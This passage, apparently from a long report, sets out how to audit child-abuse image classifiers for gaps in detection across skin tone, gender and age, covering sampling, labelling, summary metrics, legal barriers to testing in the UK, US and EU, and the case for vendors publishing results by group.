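A random sample would have to be much larger still, since some combinations are rare. Of the 35,347 people annotated in web photographs for Garcia and colleagues' study, 13,651 were labeled "man" and "White" but only 823 were labeled "woman" and "Black". An auditor would need to draw about 8,600 people at random from that collection to get 200 Black women, before dividing them by age. Auditors should instead set a target for each cell and sample until they reach it. Sutariya and Petersen's X-ray study did this, aiming for 35 positive examples of each label in each of five racial groups. For an abuse classifier with 80% recall, 35 images per cell would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

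NIST had more than 18 million images for its 2019 study of demographic differences in face recognition. With fewer images, an auditor of abuse classifiers will have to set priorities. One option is to make the sample large enough to compare skin tones, genders and age bands separately, and to use results for combinations of these groups only to identify possible problems that deserve a larger test.

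Statistical modelling can help find gaps in small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 examples. A regression uses all the data to estimate how much each attribute matters, rather than treating each group separately. The estimate for a small group therefore depends partly on children in other groups, which could hide a problem that affects only that group.

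More comparisons also produce more false findings. If an auditor tests 48 cells at the 5% level and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one "significant" gap is about 91% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect. With 48 comparisons, distinguishing 80% recall from 90% takes about 430 images per group instead of 200, which is another reason to plan a few main comparisons.

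The comparison group also matters. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* compares each group with everyone else in the test. Sutariya and Petersen compare each group with people who differ from it on every attribute, so they compare young women with older men. Both methods need fewer tests than comparing every pair of groups. However, "everyone else" may include other badly served groups, which makes the gap look smaller. With the second method, a gap between young women and older men could come from either age or gender.

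### Deciding who belongs to which group

Ideally, the people in the images would report their own group labels. ISO recommends that testers record group membership when they collect the images rather than infer it from them, because a flaw in an image can affect both the label and the system's result. The standard gives the example of lens distortion, which can change the apparent shape of a face and also make the face harder to recognise.

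Audits of abuse classifiers can follow this advice only in part. Case files may give the age and sex of an identified child, but many children remain unidentified, and a child in a generated image has no record. An audit limited to identified victims would leave out the children investigators have yet to find. Most labels will therefore be perceived attributes, and the auditor can check a sample of them against case files.

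Perceived and reported attributes are useful for different purposes. A classifier responds to pixels, so apparent skin tone may predict its errors better than the race a family would write on a form. Reported race is better for finding out whose children are less protected. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) notes that many datasets use five categories (Latino, Asian, White, Black and Other) derived from the 2000 US Census. "Asian" puts children of Indian and Japanese descent in one group, and "Latino" includes people of every skin tone. An audit that uses these categories should also measure skin tone.

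Audits usually measure skin tone on either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale. Lafargue and colleagues prefer Fitzpatrick's six types because dermatologists defined them carefully, and argue that Monk's ten shades make it hard to separate groups. But their three non-expert annotators could hardly tell types III and IV apart, so the researchers merged the two types. Garcia and colleagues' annotators had similar trouble with the six types.

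The Monk scale seems to fit pictures better than the Fitzpatrick scale, which is based on how skin reacts to the sun, because nobody can see that reaction in a photograph. Confusing two neighbouring shades does little harm if the auditor later merges the ten shades into three bands, using boundaries the plan fixed in advance.

The number of skin-tone groups can change the result considerably. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of model on two sets of skin images. The average gap in recall between the best- and worst-served groups was 20.9 points with three skin-tone groups and 28.6 points with six. Broad groups can hide real differences by averaging them out, as Paxton and colleagues argue, but small groups can also create differences by chance. If a classifier has 85% recall for everyone, the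 measured gap between the best- and worst-served groups will average about 6 points when 300 images are divided into three equal groups, and about 13 points when they are divided into six.

Paxton and colleagues avoid groups by measuring skin tone on a continuous scale. They use the individual typology angle, which software calculates from the lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*) of the skin in the picture:

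angle = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π

The individual typology angle estimates skin tone from the lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*) of skin in a picture, and a higher angle means lighter skin. No annotator has to choose a shade, but the angle changes with the lighting. If b* is 15 and poor light lowers L* from 60 to 50, the angle falls from 34° to 0° although the person's skin is the same. An auditor who relied on the angle could therefore conclude that a classifier fails on dark skin when it actually fails on dark pictures.

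Dropping images that annotators disagree about can hide a classifier's misses. Suppose the majority labels 200 abuse images as showing darker-skinned children. The annotators are unanimous about 160 of them, and the classifier catches 80% of those. The other 40 are blurred or badly lit, and it catches only half. Recall is 74% with the disputed images and 80% without them, so an audit should report both. Annotators' backgrounds also matter. Only 14% of Garcia and colleagues' annotators described their own skin as one of the three darker Fitzpatrick types.

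Using a model to label the groups saves money and spares people from viewing abuse images. But if the model tends to mislabel the images that the classifier misses, it will hide part of the gap. Suppose there are 1,000 abuse images of Black children, of which 700 are well lit and 300 are dim. The classifier catches 80% of the well-lit images and 30% of the dim ones, so its recall is 65%. The labelling model labels the child's race correctly in all the well-lit images but in only 100 of the dim ones, and assigns the rest to other groups. Recall measured on those 800 correctly labelled images is 74%. Lafargue and colleagues developed a statistical test that allows for a labelling model's errors. Correcting for the model's average error rate would not be enough here, because its errors are concentrated among the images the classifier misses. People should therefore label at least a random sample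 of all the images, including those the classifier missed.

### Comparing like with like

Groups in a test set may differ in image quality, pose, severity of abuse and how much of the picture the child fills. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing comparison of face recognition algorithms, warns that poor photography alone can create a gap. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera set at the wrong height will photograph very tall or short people from an angle.

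Matching means comparing images that are alike in these respects. For each abuse image of one group, the auditor looks for an image of the other group with the same severity of abuse and a similar age, pose and sharpness. If there are too few close matches, the auditor can calculate recall separately for each kind of image and then give both groups the same mix. Here is an invented example with 1,000 abuse images per group:

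| | Clear images caught | Dark or blurred images caught | Recall, all images | Recall, equal mix of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 of 800 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 84% | 75% |
| Group B | 340 of 400 (85%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 64% | 67.5% |
| Gap | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points | 7.5 points |

Most of the 20-point gap comes from group B having more poor-quality images, so a developer might start by improving the classifier on those. But the matched figure should never replace the original one, because the classifier still misses 36% of the abuse images depicting group B.

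Auditors should also be careful about which features they match. If cameras capture less detail in darker skin, matching on visible detail will remove part of the effect that the audit is meant to find.

### Summary measures can disagree

An audit with many groups produces a long table, and buyers will want a single number. For each face recognition algorithm, NIST publishes the lowest and highest rates of false matches (taking two different people for the same person) across 50 combinations of region, age and sex. It also gives the ratios of the highest rate to the lowest and to the average, and the Gini coefficient. NIST still calls these draft measures.

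*A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) gives a version of the Gini coefficient that corrects for having few groups. For n groups with miss rates mᵢ and an average miss rate of m̄, it is:

G = n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2n²m̄)

Three invented classifiers, each tested on four groups, show how far the measures can diverge:

| Classifier | Miss rates in the four groups | Worst-group recall | Largest gap | Highest miss rate ÷ lowest | Gini |
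|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10%, 10%, 10%, 40% | 60% | 30 points | 4.0 | 0.43 |
| Y | 30%, 35%, 35%, 40% | 60% | 10 points | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| Z | 1%, 2%, 2%, 6% | 94% | 5 points | 6.0 | 0.45 |

Classifier Z protects every group best, yet it has the worst ratio and the worst Gini coefficient. Classifier Y has the best ratio and Gini coefficient, even though it protects three groups much worse than X does and the fourth no better.

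Ratios are especially unreliable when the lowest error rate is close to zero, because a tiny change in that rate can double the result. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) recommends dividing the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates (the nth root of the product of n rates). This mean is steadier because it doesn't depend on a single group. The ISO standard also includes this measure. Z would still score far worse on it (2.7) than Y (1.1).

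The Gini coefficient can also obscure how badly one group is served. *Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment* (2024) criticises it for being rather insensitive to outliers. If an auditor added six more groups, each with a miss rate of 10%, to the results for classifier X, the coefficient would fall from 0.43 to 0.23, though the worst-served group's miss rate would still be 40%. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022), which introduced a Gini-based measure for face recognition, acknowledges that a tester could "cheat the system" by choosing groups that lower the score. It recommends publishing the grouping variables and group sizes with every result.

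The standard deviation across groups obscures how serious a bias is relative to overall performance, as *Sum of Group Error Differences* (2024) points out. Miss rates of 5% and 15% have the same standard deviation as rates of 45% and 55%, but one group is three times as likely to be missed in the first case and about 1.2 times as likely in the second.

An audit of an abuse classifier should lead with worst-group recall, because it measures protection for the children who get the least, and a developer can't improve it by making results worse for others. It should then report the largest gap in recall between groups, with the ratio of miss rates as a supplement. Some biometric measures combine false positives and false negatives into one score. The audit should report the two separately, since equal treatment of harmless photographs does not make up for missing more abuse of one group.

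### After a model update

An update can raise average recall while lowering it for one group, so auditors have to repeat the audit after every update. Running the old and new versions on the same images makes a drop easier to detect. Suppose that, of 200 abuse images of one group, both versions catch 152 and both miss 24. The old version alone catches 18 and the new version alone catches 6, so recall has dropped from 85% to 79%. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time. If the auditor had instead tested each version on a separate set of 200 images, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the same drop would be unconvincing.

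The test set also needs updating, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model to do well on the same images will eventually get results that don't hold for new ones. Auditors can keep some old images to compare results over time and add new ones to test whether the classifier can handle current abuse.

### A model results table

The classifier in this table is fictional. It screens uploads to a social network at a threshold of 0.80. Annotators rated skin tone on the Monk scale, and the auditors merged its shades into three bands before the test. No child appears twice. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals.

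| Children shown | Abuse images caught | Recall | Harmless images flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,520 of 3,000 | 84.0% (82.6–85.3) | 118 of 30,000 | 0.39% (0.33–0.47) |
| Lighter skin | 900 of 1,000 | 90.0% (88.0–91.7) | 50 of 10,000 | 0.50% (0.38–0.66) |
| Medium skin | 880 of 1,000 | 88.0% (85.8–89.9) | 48 of 10,000 | 0.48% (0.36–0.64) |
| Darker skin | 740 of 1,000 | 74.0% (71.2–76.6) | 20 of 10,000 | 0.20% (0.13–0.31) |
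| Girls | 1,266 of 1,500 | 84.4% (82.5–86.1) | 75 of 15,000 | 0.50% (0.40–0.63) |
| Boys | 1,254 of 1,500 | 83.6% (81.6–85.4) | 43 of 15,000 | 0.29% (0.21–0.39) |
| Lighter skin, matched images | 534 of 600 | 89.0% (86.2–91.3) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Darker skin, matched images | 486 of 600 | 81.0% (77.7–83.9) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Boys aged 0–2 with darker skin | 13 of 20 | 65.0% (43.3–81.9) | 0 of 300 | 0% (0–1.3) |

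In the **All** row, the classifier catches about 84% of abuse images in a set with equal numbers from each skin-tone band. It would catch about 88% on a platform where 80% of abuse images showed lighter-skinned children and the other two bands made up 10% each. The overall rate doesn't show how well the classifier works for any particular group.

Recall is high for both lighter and medium skin. The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not establish a gap between the two groups.

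The classifier catches a smaller share of abuse images of darker-skinned children than of lighter-skinned children, by 13 to 19 percentage points. It also wrongly flags fewer harmless images of darker-skinned children, so it probably gives lower scores to all images of them. If the scores are normally distributed, lowering the threshold for this group to match the 0.50% false positive rate for lighter-skinned children would raise recall only to about 83%. The classifier therefore also seems to be worse at separating abusive from harmless images of darker-skinned children.

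The classifier shows no clear gap in detection between girls and boys, and a gap of more than about 3.4 points in girls' favour is unlikely. But it wrongly flags harmless pictures of girls about 1.7 times as often as those of boys. That difference is too large to be due to chance, and recall doesn't measure it.

**Matched images.** The auditors matched 600 pairs of images by age, pose, sharpness and severity of abuse. Matching reduced the gap from 16 points to 8, so these features may explain about half of it. The table doesn't show what causes the rest. Quoting 8 points as the difference in protection would be wrong, because platforms receive unmatched images.

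For boys aged 0–2 with darker skin, recall could be anywhere from 43% to 82%, which is too wide a range to say whether they are worse protected than other darker-skinned children. The audit found no false alarms for this group, but the true rate could be as high as 1.3%, so the result doesn't prove that their families' photographs are safe from wrongful flags. The auditors need about 180 more abuse images to reach 200 for this group.

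## Who can run such audits and publish the results

The fictional audit above used 3,000 abuse images. In most countries, an outside researcher who collected them would be committing a crime, so only a few hotlines, police forces and their partners could lawfully run such an audit.

Getting access to an abuse classifier can be difficult too. ROOST explains that providers of free tools for detecting new CSAM approve only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. A university team that wanted to count false alarms on family photographs would probably have no system for doing this.

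### Ways to test without holding the images

There are four main ways round the legal obstacle, and they answer different questions.

| Kind of test | What it can measure | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests with a hotline or clearing house | Recall and false positive rate by group | How rival products do on the same images |
| Closed evaluation server | Recall by group for several products on identical images | Recall on kinds of abuse missing from the server's collection |
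| Authorised tests of image generators | How often a generator produces abusive images of each group | Recall of an upload classifier on real abuse |
| Tests on lawful images | False positives, age errors and detection of adult nudity | Missed abuse |

OpenAI tested its classifier with NCMEC and published the bad results along with the good. This kind of partnership can measure the detection gap directly, but outsiders have to trust the developer to report what it finds. Another company could run the same test, find a similar gap and publish only its average recall.

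A government can reduce that problem by appointing the evaluator itself. According to *Towards a framework for evaluating CSAM prevention and detection*, a UK government department funded five prototypes and asked the research centre REPHRAIN to evaluate them, so that academics could scrutinise them. The developers did not choose their evaluator, but the department had an interest in its own projects looking successful.

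François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation keep a set of verified images on a secure, closed evaluation server. Developers would submit their models without seeing the images and receive results broken down by type of content, demographic group and origin of the image, in a standard format for model cards. Hospitals and researchers already use similar arrangements for medical records, and NIST tests age estimators in much the same way.

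Because every product would face the same images, a buyer could finally find out whether a rival does better than OpenAI's classifier on images of Black children. The server's operator would still have to guard against some problems:

- **Repeated attempts.** Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true recall of 80% for some group, and the server has 200 images of that group. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the luckiest will score about 85%. Similar versions would vary less, but the operator should still limit submissions and publish all the results.
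- **A different model on sale.** A vendor could submit a slow, accurate version and sell a fast, weaker one. The operator could check by running both on the same lawful pictures and comparing the scores.
- **A narrow collection.** A server that held only NCMEC's past cases would share their gaps. The UK's Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files from police investigations, would be a useful second source. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes police and border officers using it to recognise known images, so using it to test commercial products would be a new purpose.

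That new purpose could cause concern. Researchers interviewed for Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* warned that someone could later repurpose data collected for child protection, for example to analyse private communications. A server that sorts abused children by race would hold exceptionally sensitive data, so its operator should release only group totals and keep the labels separate from case files. The operator should still release enough totals for outsiders to check the arithmetic, because the mistake in NIST's "ineffectiveness" score is visible only because NIST also published the rates behind it.

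Tests on lawful images are the easiest to run and could start now. They can measure false alarms on family photographs and how often an age estimator mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult. With explicit pictures of consenting adults, they can also show whether a nudity detector misses people with darker skin more often. A large gap in the detector's miss rates would be a good reason to suspect the proxy method. But a small gap would not show that an abuse classifier works equally well across groups, because it may use quite different features.

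Platforms that already review flagged images could also estimate how many abuse images they miss by running two classifiers side by side. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. ROOST's free review tool, Coop, now supports both OpenAI's classifier and Google's Content Safety API. Suppose that, for one group of children, reviewers confirm 80 abuse images flagged by classifier A and 75 flagged by classifier B, with 60 on both lists. A caught 60 of the 75 that B found, which suggests that A's recall for this group is 80%.

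The method works only if the two classifiers' errors are independent. If both miss the same dark pictures and there are really 130 abuse images of that group, A's recall is only 62%. A shared weakness on one group could hide the gap the platform was looking for. The comparison can show that one classifier is much worse than the other, but it can't show that both are good.

### What UK law permits

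The UK has created a legal route for testing whether image generators will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers have until now relied on indirect and imperfect methods because they could not lawfully check this. The government argued in a memorandum to the UK Parliament that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed.

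Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, lets a government minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. A tester is protected only if the regulations are in place and it has an authorisation, which AISI expects only a small number of organisations to get. AISI and the Home Office are consulting on the conditions.

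The defence covers tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material. An upload classifier can't create anything, so measuring its recall on confirmed abuse images does not seem to qualify. Testing an image generator with its output filter switched on probably does. An authorised tester could compare how often the whole system lets through abusive images of children in different groups, which is close to measuring how well it protects each group from people who use that generator to make such images. The tester could also compare groups of adults, because the Act's list of offences includes creating fake intimate images of adults.

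Even so, the results of such a test might not apply to photographs of real abuse, because the filter might do better or worse on those than on images from one generator. The Act also lets the government authorise testing but does not require any company to do it. When ministers announced the plan in November 2025, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought more was needed.

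More British platforms may soon depend on classifiers that no outsider can test. Rules that Ofcom finalised on 16 November 2026 would require large platforms to detect previously unseen CSAM in content that users share publicly, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They would also require platforms to permanently ban adults found sharing CSAM, with some exceptions, so false alarms could do more harm.

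### US proposals and EU rules

US developers have no equivalent of the British defence, even for tests with simulated CSAM. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen US child-protection law, with feedback from NCMEC, Thorn and the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025, would encourage developers to screen their training data for known CSAM, which is a different task from measuring what a classifier misses.

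To help outside audits of abuse classifiers, a US legal exception would have to let an independent body run other companies' models on confirmed abuse images and publish the results. An exception that protected only developers who test their own generators would not allow such audits.

Labelling people by race raises a separate legal problem in the European Union, where data on racial or ethnic origin has special protection. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. A platform's upload classifier may not be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have extended the permission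 to AI systems in general. Neither version of the permission covers possessing the abuse images being labelled.

A temporary exception to EU privacy rules also let messaging services scan voluntarily for CSAM until 3 April 2026. Services had to report false positives, but not their recall for each group of children. Thorn's *Trust and Safety Resources and Tools* (2020), a page that Thorn still updates, warns that a new legal gap is jeopardising detection in Europe. If services scan less there, fewer European cases will reach the collections that developers use for training and testing.

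François and colleagues blame a lack of technical transparency for halting several child-safety programmes in the EU. Better error figures might have helped lawmakers, but many opponents of scanning object to companies searching private messages at all, and a model card showing excellent results for every group would not answer that objection.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The ban covers AI-generated CSAM too. It could reduce the number of abusive images, particularly of women and girls, that filters have to catch, but enforcing it won't reveal which groups those filters miss most often.

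### A small market with little to compare

Vendors have little commercial reason to publish their error rates. François and colleagues point out that general AI developers compete for users, and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts over two million models, most with some documentation. By contrast, fewer than five companies sold classifiers for new abuse images in April 2026. Buyers are few and switching is expensive, so a vendor loses little business by not publishing.

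Thorn's *2025 impact report* is an example of what vendors do publish. It reports that 86 technology companies used Thorn's detection products, that customers processed 415.3 billion files and that the products found 5,303,413 suspected CSAM files. If the suspected files were all among those processed, that is about one in 78,000.

These numbers measure how much Thorn's customers use its products. Even if every suspected file really was CSAM, the products might have caught 90% of 5.9 million abusive files or half of 10.6 million, and the report would look the same. The total also doesn't show whether detection rates differ between demographic groups, or by how much.

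Google publishes counts of its reports to NCMEC and of the accounts it disables, but these counts have the same limitation. Neither Google nor Thorn had published a model card for its abuse classifier when Rodriguez and colleagues wrote in November 2026. Either company may have measured recall by skin tone and found no serious gap, but its customers have no way of knowing.

ROOST is trying to make it more obvious when vendors don't supply information about their classifiers. Its tool Coop has a space for a model card beside every outside classifier it supports, and leaves the fields empty if the vendor supplies nothing. This may embarrass vendors a little, but a platform with no better alternative will probably use the classifier anyway.

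ROOST has also begun independent research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, led by Rebecca Portnoff, who has headed data science at Thorn. Her experience should help, since few people know both the technology and the legal limits. But the project will need clear safeguards against conflicts of interest, because OpenAI and Google were among ROOST's early backers and ROOST helped launch the OpenAI classifier that such research might assess. Publishing the test plan in advance and every vendor's results in full would make the research more credible.

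OpenAI's model card also calls for shared, independent benchmarks. Portnoff's project could provide one if it gets lawful access to confirmed images through a body such as NCMEC. Without that access, it could still compare vendors' documents and test for false alarms, but it could not determine which vendor's classifier misses the most abuse.

### Should companies publish the gaps?

François and colleagues want model cards to report error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region. They argue that a platform that knows where its classifier is weak can send more of the affected images to human reviewers or add other safeguards. They also say, from experience, that organisations often give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, helped invent model cards in 2019, so their preference for the format is unsurprising. Their practical argument is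 still good, because platforms can't compensate for a weakness they don't know about.

Critics worry that publishing a classifier's weaknesses will help offenders. François and colleagues reply that computer security experts generally consider secrecy a poor main defence, because attackers find weaknesses on their own. They recommend several layers of protection, so that one failure does not expose everything.

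The case for publishing flaws in ordinary software applies less well to abuse classifiers, for two reasons. Someone looking for flaws in ordinary software can often experiment in private, but an offender who tests a platform's abuse classifier risks a report to the police with every upload. Secrecy therefore protects abuse classifiers better than it protects most software. Repairs are also slower, because retraining a classifier may require images that nobody has yet collected and verified, whereas a software company can often fix a flaw in days.

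An offender could, in principle, exploit a published gap before the developer closes it. Publication changes little for photographs of a child someone is already abusing, because the offender can't choose the child's appearance and can't tell from an average whether a particular picture will be flagged. The danger is greater with AI-generated images, because the person making them chooses whom they show. A published gap might lead some of these people to target the group with the least protection.

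If a company publishes recall for a broad group, platforms can see that they need extra safeguards, but offenders learn little about any single image. Examples of missed images, or the visual features that caused the misses, would be far more useful to offenders, so companies should share them only with vetted platforms and researchers.

Timing can reduce the remaining risk. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. A classifier's developer could similarly warn its customers first, so they can lower thresholds and add reviewers before the results become public. Without a public deadline, a company could postpone publication indefinitely while waiting for a perfect fix. With these precautions, the case for publishing recall by group is stronger than the case against it.

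The fear of liability is harder to dismiss. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that companies worry about criticism and lawsuits, and answer that hiding a risk doesn't make it go away. Children do remain at risk whether or not a company publishes its results, but that doesn't solve the company's legal problem. A table showing 61.3% recall for one group is evidence that the company knew about the gap, while a competitor that never ran the test has no such table that could be used against it in court.

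Lawmakers could remove much of that disadvantage by requiring every vendor to run the test and publish the results. They could also protect companies from being sued merely for publishing an honest result, while still holding them responsible if they do nothing about a gap it reveals. Blanket immunity would go too far, because it would let a company disclose the same gap every year without fixing it.

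Companies can also object that without a shared benchmark, their results would look bad next to a rival that used an easier test set or published nothing. François and colleagues call this a "tragedy of first movers" and urge companies to publish imperfect evaluations anyway and describe the test data and its limits. OpenAI has now gone first, which makes it easier for others to follow.

They are right that a perfect benchmark could take years. But buyers should not use the first few cards to rank products, because a vendor that tested mainly on clear, explicit photographs could report a smaller gap than OpenAI and still protect Black children less well. Until several products are tested on the same images, a card is most useful for tracking one product over time, provided its developer keeps part of the test set unchanged.

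### What happened after the Gender Shades audit

Rodriguez and colleagues also argue that transparency leads companies to reduce racial bias. They cite a follow-up study to Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of software that classifies faces as male or female.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each face by gender and skin type. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, while their error rates for lighter-skinned men were below 1%.

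Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products in August 2018, about six months after the first results came out. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, two companies not named in the first audit.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
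| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

These improvements are too large to be due to chance. The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's software went from about 56 mistakes to 4. The average error of the three named companies fell from 30.0% to 7.5%, while the two unnamed companies averaged 26.9% in the second test.

This is encouraging evidence that naming companies works, but it is not a controlled experiment. The first round did not test Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have been improving from a worse start. The named companies also knew which kind of photographs the auditors used, so some of their progress on well-lit official portraits may not have carried over to ordinary snapshots.

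The conditions that helped Gender Shades succeed are mostly absent for abuse classifiers. In Gender Shades, outsiders chose the companies, ran the test with lawful pictures and repeated it without asking permission. The companies could then get more photographs of darker-skinned women to train on. The developer of an abuse classifier can decide whether to allow testing, and has to rely on others for more images of the children its classifier misses.

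OpenAI's card names only OpenAI, so it puts less pressure on the industry than Gender Shades did, but it gives the company a published recall figure to improve on. If OpenAI tests its next version on the same images and recall for those tagged as Black rises well above 61.3%, without falling for other groups, that will be the first direct evidence that publishing results can narrow a gap in detecting child abuse. A closed evaluation server could then show whether companies that publish their results improve faster than those that don't.
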